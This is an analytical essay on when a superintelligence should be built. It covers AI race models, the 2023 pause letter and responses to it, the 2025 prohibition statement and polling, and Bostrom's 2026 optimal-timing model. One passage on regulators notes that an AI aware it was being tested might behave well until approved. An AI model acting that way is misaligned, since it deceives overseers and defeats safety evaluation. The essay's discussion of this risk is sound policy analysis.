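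Firms gain from restraint only if the danger is considerable. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety research. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster would then have to be above about 10% a year for two equally advanced firms to make more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. If safety research moved at 90% of their top speed, the threshold would be 2%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game where players commit to safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of a setback is below about 52%, and safe development is the only one when it is above 92%.

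Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can't slow down in return for the rival doing the same. Knowledge of rivals is therefore likely to help when teams can respond to each other or reach an agreement, and to do harm otherwise.

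### Whether a later race would be closer

None of these models includes a date for the Singularity. Waiting matters if it changes the number of teams, their enmity or the size of the leader's advantage.

Waiting would probably increase the number of teams able to build a superintelligence. McAleese argued that a hardware overhang would allow organisations with small budgets to build one, and that they might have no money for a safety team. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. McAleese considered having large laboratories spend heavily on hardware so that one of them would build a superintelligence first, but this would also leave less time for alignment research.

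Cheaper computing would also make developers harder to watch. Shulman and Armstrong noted that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. That is less true of the most advanced models in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the computing equipment at the largest site, Colossus 2, has a power capacity of 946 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide. If the same work could one day run on ordinary machines, inspectors could no longer rely on finding such sites.

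Waiting could either reduce or increase enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommended joint projects, shared technology and agreed aims, all of which take time to arrange. But relations between countries can also get worse, and McAleese warned that a war would make cooperation much harder.

How waiting affects the leading team's advantage depends on who waits. If the leading team stops alone, it uses up its lead. That reduces the danger if the team uses the time to take precautions, which is how a lead makes development safer in the 2013 model. If it just stops working, its rivals catch up and it has less time for precautions when it starts again. If every team stops for the same period, the lead need not change.

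A short lead in AI could be decisive. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union finish second. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a country only months behind in AI could be many technological generations behind after an intelligence explosion. If AIs made research 20 times faster, a three-month lead would be equal to five years of progress at the old rate. A large overhang makes such a speed-up more likely, so a later race could be fiercer even with the same number of teams and the same gaps between them.

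### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, the order Yudkowsky had wanted in 1999. Bostrom reasoned that a well-made superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would offer no protection against a superintelligence.

Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 5%. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces only the first risk and has a 90% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. Superintelligence first is the better order whatever the two risks are, so the argument holds even if superintelligence is the most dangerous technology. This is a reason to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, but not to develop it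 any faster than that requires.

Bostrom pointed out that the argument assumes superintelligence is equally risky no matter when people build it. In the example, if waiting reduced its risk from 10% to below about 5.3%, people would do better to let nanotechnology come first. He thought there were strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and many of the best ideas were less than ten years old. Countries might also become more peaceful and people better at thinking about distant dangers. He was less sure about technologies such as surveillance and lie detection, which could help people enforce agreements but also help a dictatorship last for ever.

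Faster computer hardware could make the Singularity both earlier and more dangerous. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's reasons. With enough computing power, people can build an AI by brute force and need to understand less about how it works. Faster hardware also increases the likely overhang and gives small projects a better chance. So an early Singularity is gentler if it comes from better software, but not if it comes from better hardware. But hardware also made the internet possible, which helped people who worried about AI find each other. Bostrom suspected that hardware was already good enough for such purposes. Kenzi Amodei answered that people in the 1800s could have thought they had enough machines.

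Brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a human brain into a computer, raises another question about the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg had suggested pursuing it to get an early Singularity limited by hardware instead of a late, sharp one. Emulations might also share human values. But people trying to build emulations might learn enough about the brain to build a less human-like AI first. Even if they succeeded, they or their emulations might later develop AI and have to survive a second transition. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he was unsure about the combined risk of the two.

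### More capable people as preparation

Cognitive enhancement, for example through genetic selection, could make people better able to manage the transition, but it would probably also help them build AI sooner. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's arguments, therefore lists enhancement as both a danger and a way to solve the control problem.

The case for enhancement depends on it helping safety work more than AI development. McAleese thought this likely, because people can build AI by trial and error but may have only one chance to control a superintelligence. Foresight and mathematical ability would then matter more for safety than for building AI. If enhancement made both kinds of work twice as fast, people would reach the Singularity in half the time with the same preparation.

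Genetic enhancement also takes a long time. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post on economic growth imagined that large numbers of extremely intelligent people might be born in 15 years and dominate AI programming 15 years later, in about 2043. That is before the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050 but long after Patel's date of 2030. So enhancement is a reason to prefer a later Singularity only if the delay lasts decades. McAleese proposed quicker substitutes, such as recruiting more safety researchers and breaking the alignment problem into smaller parts that they could test experimentally.

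Bostrom also considered an argument that starting AI research early gives people more time to prepare. As Betz reconstructs it, society will prepare seriously only after a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. An effort that starts early begins with more primitive technology and takes longer, which leaves more time for serious preparation. This was a reason to start early, but not to finish early. Large efforts are well under way in 2026, so the same reasoning now favours lengthening the time left to prepare.

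### Economic growth and the pace of safety work

Bostrom imagined an accelerator that sped up everything. It would change only the timing, because every invention, treaty and mistake would still happen in the same order. Faster economic growth therefore matters to safety only if it helps some kinds of work more than others.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that slower growth would improve the chances of Friendly AI (FAI), his term for AI whose goals are good for people. He thought that Friendly AI depended on a long series of insights, each building on the last, while people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. A richer world could put more people to work on the pieces at once, but it couldn't speed up the series of insights as much.

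Suppose that safety work takes 20 years however many people work on it, while building an AGI takes a million years of individual work. With 50,000 researchers, the AGI is ready after 20 years, just as the safety work finishes. With 100,000, it is ready after 10 years, when the safety work is half done. Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where the default date for unfriendly AI was 2055 than one where it was 2035. He was asking whether a good person should turn down chances to help the economy grow, not recommending that people sabotage it.

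Paul Christiano replied that this relied on a long list of claims. He thought there was less than a 1% chance that all of them were true, and that the effect would be small even if they were. Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost any event look improbable by listing steps it supposedly needs and ignoring the other ways it could happen.

Other readers of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* questioned the effect of growth. They argued that safety research had very little money, so extra wealth might help it more than it helped the semiconductor industry, which already had plenty. A stagnant society might also be more bitter, less cooperative and more willing to take technological risks to restore growth. Growth in the poorest countries, meanwhile, would add almost nothing to AI research. A reader of the EA Forum's *Existential risk and economic growth* raised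 a simpler argument by Wei Dai, that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives people more time to change that balance. But they have to use the time to do so, because if both kinds of work slow down equally, the unsafe kind still finishes first.

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2014 essay, *On Progress and Prosperity*. He argued that general progress helps people in the near future but has little effect on how the distant future turns out, because it mostly makes the same events happen sooner. Dangerous inventions arrive earlier, and so do the means of dealing with them. Dangers whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroids, are an exception, but they are too unlikely to matter much. On this view, changing the growth rate would do little to make the Singularity safer or more dangerous.

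### Goertzel's limited AI

In a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested using AI itself to create the delay. A machine somewhat, but not overwhelmingly, more intelligent than people would watch the whole world and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened humanity, including a full superintelligence, until people better understood what they were doing. Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom's approach as regulating AI heavily and perhaps restricting it to a small set of government-approved researchers.

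A working AI nanny would solve several problems with waiting. Rivals couldn't race, nobody could exploit a hardware overhang, and the nanny could reduce background risk in the meantime. Shulman and Armstrong made a related suggestion that whoever gained a decisive lead from early AI systems might use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps.

People would first have to control the nanny, which means giving a superhuman machine goals that it keeps for decades and stopping it from making itself more intelligent. Anyone who could do that would already have solved much of the control problem. If an immediate Singularity had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a nanny allowed enough preparation to reduce this to 5%, building the nanny would be worthwhile only if its own risk of catastrophe were below about 47%. That limit is generous, but the calculation leaves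 out the chance that whoever controls the nanny uses it to rule permanently, and it assumes that people could build a nanny before somebody built something stronger.

### Which date each effect favours

| What changes during the wait | Date it favours | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows faster than software | Earlier | Nobody limits chips |
| Small groups become able to compete | Earlier | The computing power needed becomes cheap |
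| Another dangerous technology arrives | Earlier | People can't delay it too |
| Researchers learn how to control AI | Later | They do the work, and it applies to the final system |
| Enhanced people join the research | Later | The wait lasts decades |
| Relations between rivals change | Unsettled | Whether they make agreements or become more hostile |
| Rivals learn more about each other | Unsettled | Whether they can respond to what they learn |
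| The economy grows | Unsettled | Whether safety work gains more than AI development |

An effect that raises transition risk can make a later date better. In the main example of Binder's rule, safety work removes a fifth of the transition risk each year and the best wait is 21 years. Suppose a growing overhang also adds 15% to transition risk each year. The risk then falls by only 8% a year, since 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92. The best wait rises to about 45 years, because people need longer to make the launch safe enough. Launching at once becomes best only if the overhang adds about 25% a year, which would cancel out the safety work.

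## The dispute over a pause, 2023 to 2025

Before 2023, few people argued about when the Singularity should come. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Days later, on 22 March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that proposed slowing AI development and made the Singularity's timing a policy question.

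### What the letter asked for

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market.

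The signatories argued that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They didn't think "unelected tech leaders" should decide whether to create minds that might one day replace people. OpenAI had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories said that point had come.

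The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" suggested that a delay would do little harm, because people could enjoy a long "AI summer" while they learned to use the systems they already had. This is a fair point about ordinary economic benefits, but a pause would also delay any cures that only a much more capable AI could find.

More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but the laboratories did not agree to pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (September 2023), the Future of Life Institute credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation about AI risk. By then the institute was pressing for regulation.

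### The accelerationists' answer

The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement had rejected this kind of control a year earlier. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by a founder writing as beff, argues that civilisation is too complex and chaotic for regulators to steer, and that free competition adapts to new technology better than any plan. It also claims that physics favours forms of matter that capture more energy, including more intelligent forms, and that people should follow this "will of the universe".

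The founder has "no particular allegiance" to biological life and expects intelligence to move into other materials to spread to the stars. On this view, as on Yudkowsky's in 1999, humans need not benefit. Even if physics favours an outcome, that doesn't make the outcome good. One reader compared the founder's argument to a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will be useful to younger living things.

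The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case was much more about people. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called the development of AI "a moral obligation". He expected it to give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a capable assistant, and eventually to help cure all diseases. He went further four months later in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder".

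Fortune (2023) asked in reply who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what about the lives that AI could end. The first question leaves out that a pause on general models could also delay their medical uses. The second is harder for Andreessen to answer. At the death rate used earlier, a six-month delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

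Andreessen didn't make this comparison, because he thought there was no chance that AI would decide to kill everyone. He called the idea a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code, did not evolve to fight for survival, and no more wants anything than a toaster does. But a program can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program plays to win, though it has no feelings about winning. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits and as mere code when he dismisses its dangers.

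Andreessen made a better point when he asked what evidence would show that the fear of AI was mistaken, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. Supporters of a pause need an answer, at least so that they know when to end it.

Andreessen also suspected the motives of people who wanted regulation. He compared them to the supporters of alcohol prohibition in the United States, who included sincere Baptists and bootleggers who profited from the ban. In his view, the bootleggers of AI were large companies that wanted rules to keep out competitors, and researchers whose salaries depended on alarm about AI. The same suspicion applies to Andreessen, because his firm, a16z, invests in AI companies.

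The essay ends with two arguments that don't depend on AI being harmless. One is that anybody can learn to build AI, so stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. The other is Vinge's argument about competition, with China as the competitor. Andreessen thought the greatest risk of all was that China might achieve global dominance in AI. He wanted the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as they could and use it for defence against criminals and hostile states.

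In the manifesto, Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while the rest goes to everyone else. The benefits of superintelligence might not spread that widely, because the estimate comes from technologies whose makers needed customers, and the owner of a superintelligence might not need any.

### What the extra months would be for

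In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who thought it was dangerous. Many of them had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers couldn't find anybody to defend that proposal, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

Developers probably needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, so a six-month pause might not delay anything. If it did, it would create a hardware overhang and leave rivals closer behind. It would also give researchers more time to work on alignment, but they had only weak models to study. Nora Belrose, the leading opponent of a pause in the debate, thought that theoretical work done before capable models existed had been worse than useless, because it had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan objected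 that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had got some things right and had even described something like the direction of modern alignment research. Alexander thought the book contained useful theory, but that most of its practical suggestions were out of date.

If Belrose was right, a month-long pause in 2023 would have improved safety much less than the same pause later. Supporters of a pause could answer this in two ways.

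Supporters of a pause could point to work that doesn't need powerful models. The letter had asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Six months is very short for this work, so David Manheim proposed pausing until it was finished. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration would approve small systems quickly but examine the most advanced ones for danger signs, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. These tests would provide some of the evidence Andreessen demanded.

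Yudkowsky had complained in 2008 that drug regulators kill people by being too cautious. Alexander suggested that people may want an overly cautious regulator when the danger is extinction. His example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he credited with preventing major accidents by blocking almost all new reactors. This slightly overstates its record, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, four years after the commission began work. Blocking new reactors also did nothing to make existing ones safer. An AI regulator could be deceived too, because an AI that knew it was being tested might behave well until it was approved.

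The other answer was to save the pause for when it would achieve most. In what Alexander calls a "surgical pause", developers stop just before they build dangerous AI, when researchers have the best models to study. The pause lasts slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals, so if China is two years behind, they can wait for just under two years. A single leading laboratory could do this without a treaty. But perhaps nobody would recognise the right moment or know how large the lead is. By 2026 Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months.

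Some participants wanted a complete stop instead, because they expected AIs to deceive regulators or to be dangerous even during testing. Alexander thought a stop might gain a few decades before better algorithms and ordinary computers let people train a dangerous AI on a laptop. He thought governments would then have to restrict all computing or give up.

After the debate, Manheim was convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he was right, evidence about how hard alignment is should bring the two sides closer.

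### How a pause could do harm

In 2026 Bostrom listed fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many had come up in the 2023 debate.

**Less careful developers catch up.** The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without one, perhaps by working remotely. Belrose also expected governments in those countries to invest heavily to get ahead while they could.

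Supporters replied that the pausing countries could pressure the others to join and refuse to export advanced chips. Manheim pointed out that countries had successfully banned human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals, and that arms treaties had resulted in fewer nuclear powers than there would otherwise have been. Gerald Monroe drew the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, because many countries built them anyway. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, since cloning offers little military advantage and industry found substitutes for the chemicals. Their history suggests that a treaty can keep most countries out of a race but not the most powerful ones, which matter most for AI. Manheim later admitted that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

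**Work moves out of sight.** Companies might keep training models in secret, including on computers in other countries. If the rules exempted national security, the work might move into military programmes, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.

The best answer to the danger from secret military work is a pause without exemptions that each side can check. Bostrom agrees that an international ban with effective verification might avoid some of that danger. He also suggests a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. Such inspections work only while dangerous AI needs enormous sites.

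Safety researchers can't study models that a pause prevents anyone from building. Belrose also feared that they would need government approval for their experiments, in case these made AI more capable, and that this would slow their work as drug regulation slows medicine. Supporters of a pause could reply that researchers would still have the existing models, which would be more informative the later the pause began, and that the rules could exempt safety experiments on them. But the objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers learn the easiest lessons from the existing models first.

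**A pause could become permanent.** In the debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that had lasted, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anybody intending it. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

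The usual reply is that nobody could enforce a permanent pause. When Alexander entered drastic restrictions on computing power into an online forecasting tool, he could delay its date for the Singularity only from 2040 to 2070. But he admitted that people a century ago would also have thought it impossible for California to stop most housebuilding. A pause could have a fixed end date, though a government could renew it.

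Under Alexander's own estimates, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on its length. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of extinction or severe social decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. If that decline is as bad as extinction and the 50% is spread evenly over the century, at about 0.7% a year, a five-year pause adds about 3.4% of risk from other causes. It is worthwhile if it brings the risk from AI below about 17%. Under these assumptions, a hundred-year pause can't be worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe, because it leaves a 50% chance of a good outcome instead of 80%. Alexander thought the other dangers would take a few generations to become critical, which would make the added risk from a short pause even smaller.

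Belrose thought that a successful global ban would require some degree of global tyranny, and Bostrom also lists a shift towards totalitarian government as a risk. Alexander thought this worry was silly. He argued that global treaties normally fail because countries don't sign or keep to them, as with climate agreements, and that voters who dislike AI would rebel once a ban affected their own computers. If he is right, a ban is unlikely to lead to tyranny, but it is also unlikely to last.

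Quintin Pope worried that power could become concentrated even without a world government. He argued that AI already helps people turn money and political power into more power, and that rules that entrust AI to only a few large companies would make this worse. He preferred rules that limited such uses of AI or helped smaller laboratories catch up. Racing to superintelligence doesn't avoid the problem, since the winner could have more power than any regulator.

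Apart from hardware overhang, the dangers Bostrom describes come mainly from bad timing, bad rules or the politics of the campaign. He doesn't answer them one by one, but each has a plausible reply.

| What could go wrong | A reply |
|---|---|
| People pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again | Make the pause depend on danger signs instead of a date |
| Rules add paperwork without reducing the danger | Apply them only to the most advanced systems, and test those systems directly |
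| Nobody pauses, no disaster follows, and people stop listening to warnings | State the warning as a probability, since one good outcome doesn't refute a 10% risk |
| Talk of a pause shows governments how important AI is, and they compete harder | Governments were already competing |
| The economy shrinks and countries become more hostile | Let companies keep selling and improving uses of existing AI |
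| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and other dangers | Keep the pause short, and use existing AI for defence |
| Some campaigners turn violent and opinion becomes polarised | Build support across parties and reject violence |
| AI companies close ranks and push out safety researchers | Fund safety research publicly |

These replies are mostly about how to design a good pause, whereas Bostrom worries that governments will produce a bad one. He gives no probabilities for his fourteen dangers, so we can infer little from the length of the list about how likely a pause is to do more harm than good. He also grants that a failed campaign for a pause could help, for instance if governments funded more safety research instead.

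Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries a greater risk of bureaucracy, military development and a ban that outlives its purpose. An international ban could keep AI development from moving to another country, but it is the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left outside it and the safeguards against evasion would also make it hard to end.

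### Yudkowsky and Soares's global ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accepted that trade-off. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would largely avoid a hardware overhang, but it would require far more enforcement than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom points out that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to build it safely.

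In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement he wrote with Soares, Yudkowsky says it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds more intelligent than its own. They reject the idea that people must gamble on AI now or give up its benefits for good, writing that "'Now or never' is a false dichotomy." In their view, the choice is between rushing ahead, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly.

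Humanity can wait for a later Singularity, but an 85-year-old may have no later chance. Bostrom answered the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by observing that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that delay would lead to more deaths only if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people". They think sick and dying people would have a better chance without superintelligence, because biomedical researchers could keep looking for cures with the help of specialised AI systems, and people who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either.

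The strength of this reply depends on how likely superintelligence is to go well. For someone who will certainly die before a delayed Singularity, brain preservation is the better bet only if it is more likely to succeed than an immediate Singularity is to go well. Preservation would need more than a 1% chance of success if the immediate Singularity had a 1% chance of going well, but more than 80% if the Singularity had an 80% chance. Nobody has ever revived a person this way, and doing so would depend on later generations having the technology and choosing to use it. Very few people have arranged to have their brains preserved, so the method would save hardly anyone unless it became much more common.

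Specialised AI is a more convincing alternative, because it could help everybody. But it's uncertain how much progress it could make against ageing without the general abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban. The argument about consent applies to both sides, because nobody has asked the dying whether they would accept a ban that might deny them a cure.

### The 2025 statement and public opinion

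In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The signatories included conservative commentators, former national security officials and Prince Harry. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute had counted about 134,000 signatures by August 2026, more than four times as many as in 2023.

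The new statement avoided some of the old letter's weaknesses. It set conditions for ending the delay instead of a fixed number of months, and it didn't restrict existing kinds of AI. But it didn't explain who would enforce the prohibition, or how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, quotes its more limited aim of showing how many experts and public figures opposed a rush.

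The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted in the weeks before the launch and described in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Transformer reports that 30% thought people should never develop superhuman AI.

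Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that figure, because people who don't endorse unregulated development may want a regulated race or have no opinion. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first, and respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a possible cure for ageing or a rival country that wouldn't wait.

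In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, but 79% of all adults also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If both polls are accurate, at least 43% of Americans want superintelligence to wait for proof of safety and also want their country to stay ahead (64 + 79 − 100 = 43). A pause might satisfy both wishes if rivals also observed it, but could disappoint these people if the United States paused alone.

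## Bostrom's 2026 model of the best date for people alive today

In 2003 Bostrom left open how people who count only present lives should balance speed against safety. He returned to the problem in February 2026 with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper is about the best date for people alive today, if all that matters is how long and how well they live. It leaves out future generations and subjects he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

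Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is the right standard. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that the view might be one component of a more plausible, complex one, and that he wanted to find out what it implies. He also warns in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### Launch now or never

The first calculation has only two options, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone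 dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly better than a certain 40. The break-even risk falls to 33% if success adds only 20 years to people's lives, but rises to 67% if those longer lives are also twice as good.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the chance of catastrophe to stand for the share of people who would die. A LessWrong reader noticed that the calculation therefore treats a 97% risk that everyone dies the same as a deal that certainly kills 97% of humanity and gives 1,400 years of life each to the other 3%. The reader thought almost everyone would find that deal horrible. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that it ignores how the benefits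 are shared.

The 97% figure also has little to do with when to launch, because it compares launching now with never launching, and people may be able to launch a safer system later.

### The best date when the risk is falling

The next model lets people choose the date. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the risk after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety work advances, so at time *t* it is *P* = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Life expectancy is then:

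*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>(1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years they would gain.

Now suppose people consider waiting slightly longer. For each year of waiting, safety work adds *rP* to the chance of success, which is worth *rP*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years of life. People also get to live through the year itself. But a proportion *m*<sub>0</sub> of them die, and each of those loses a 1 − *P* chance of another 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years. The best time to launch is when the gains and losses are equal:

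*rP*/*m*<sub>1</sub> + 1 = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>, which gives *P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Bostrom's appendix expresses this result as a waiting time, *t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]. If *t* is zero or less, people should launch immediately.

This example uses Bostrom's mortality figures, *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, and assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, so that *r* = 0.223. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.248, or about 9.8%, which takes 7.3 years. Waiting until then gives them a life expectancy of about 1,059 years, compared with 700 if they launch at once.

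This is nearly the same formula as Binder's impersonal rule, but ordinary deaths replace dangers to humanity as a whole. The wait is shorter because ordinary deaths are much more common. With the same safety progress and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, Binder's rule gave a wait of 21 years and a final risk of 0.45%. If people in Bostrom's model waited 21 years, their life expectancy would be only about 841 years, because 41% of them would die during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole.

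The table gives the best waits from several starting risks. The target risk in the second column doesn't depend on where the risk starts.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10.2 years |
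| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but a LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model found that 14.3 was a misprint.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon falls so low that waiting longer gains little. When it is slow, waiting doesn't reduce the risk enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. From a starting risk of 50%, launching at once is best if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. The best wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

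Another reader worried that people who repeated the calculation every year would always get the same wait and never launch. That would happen only if the risk had stopped falling. In the main example, after one year the risk has fallen to 40% and the recalculated wait is 6.3 years.

A more serious weakness is the model's death rate. A constant risk of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, while the real figure is about 0.75%. People have around 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short wait. With a death rate close to the real one, the best wait in the main example is about 12 years instead of 7, which is also what Binder's rule gives when it includes ordinary deaths.

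### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then considers that people may care less about years in the distant future, expect life after the launch to be better, and dislike risking the years they already have. The table adds these one at a time, starting from a 50% risk.

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Launch now | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
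| With 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 7.8 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 5.6 years | 3.2 years |
| And caution about gambles | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 6.5 years | 3.6 years |

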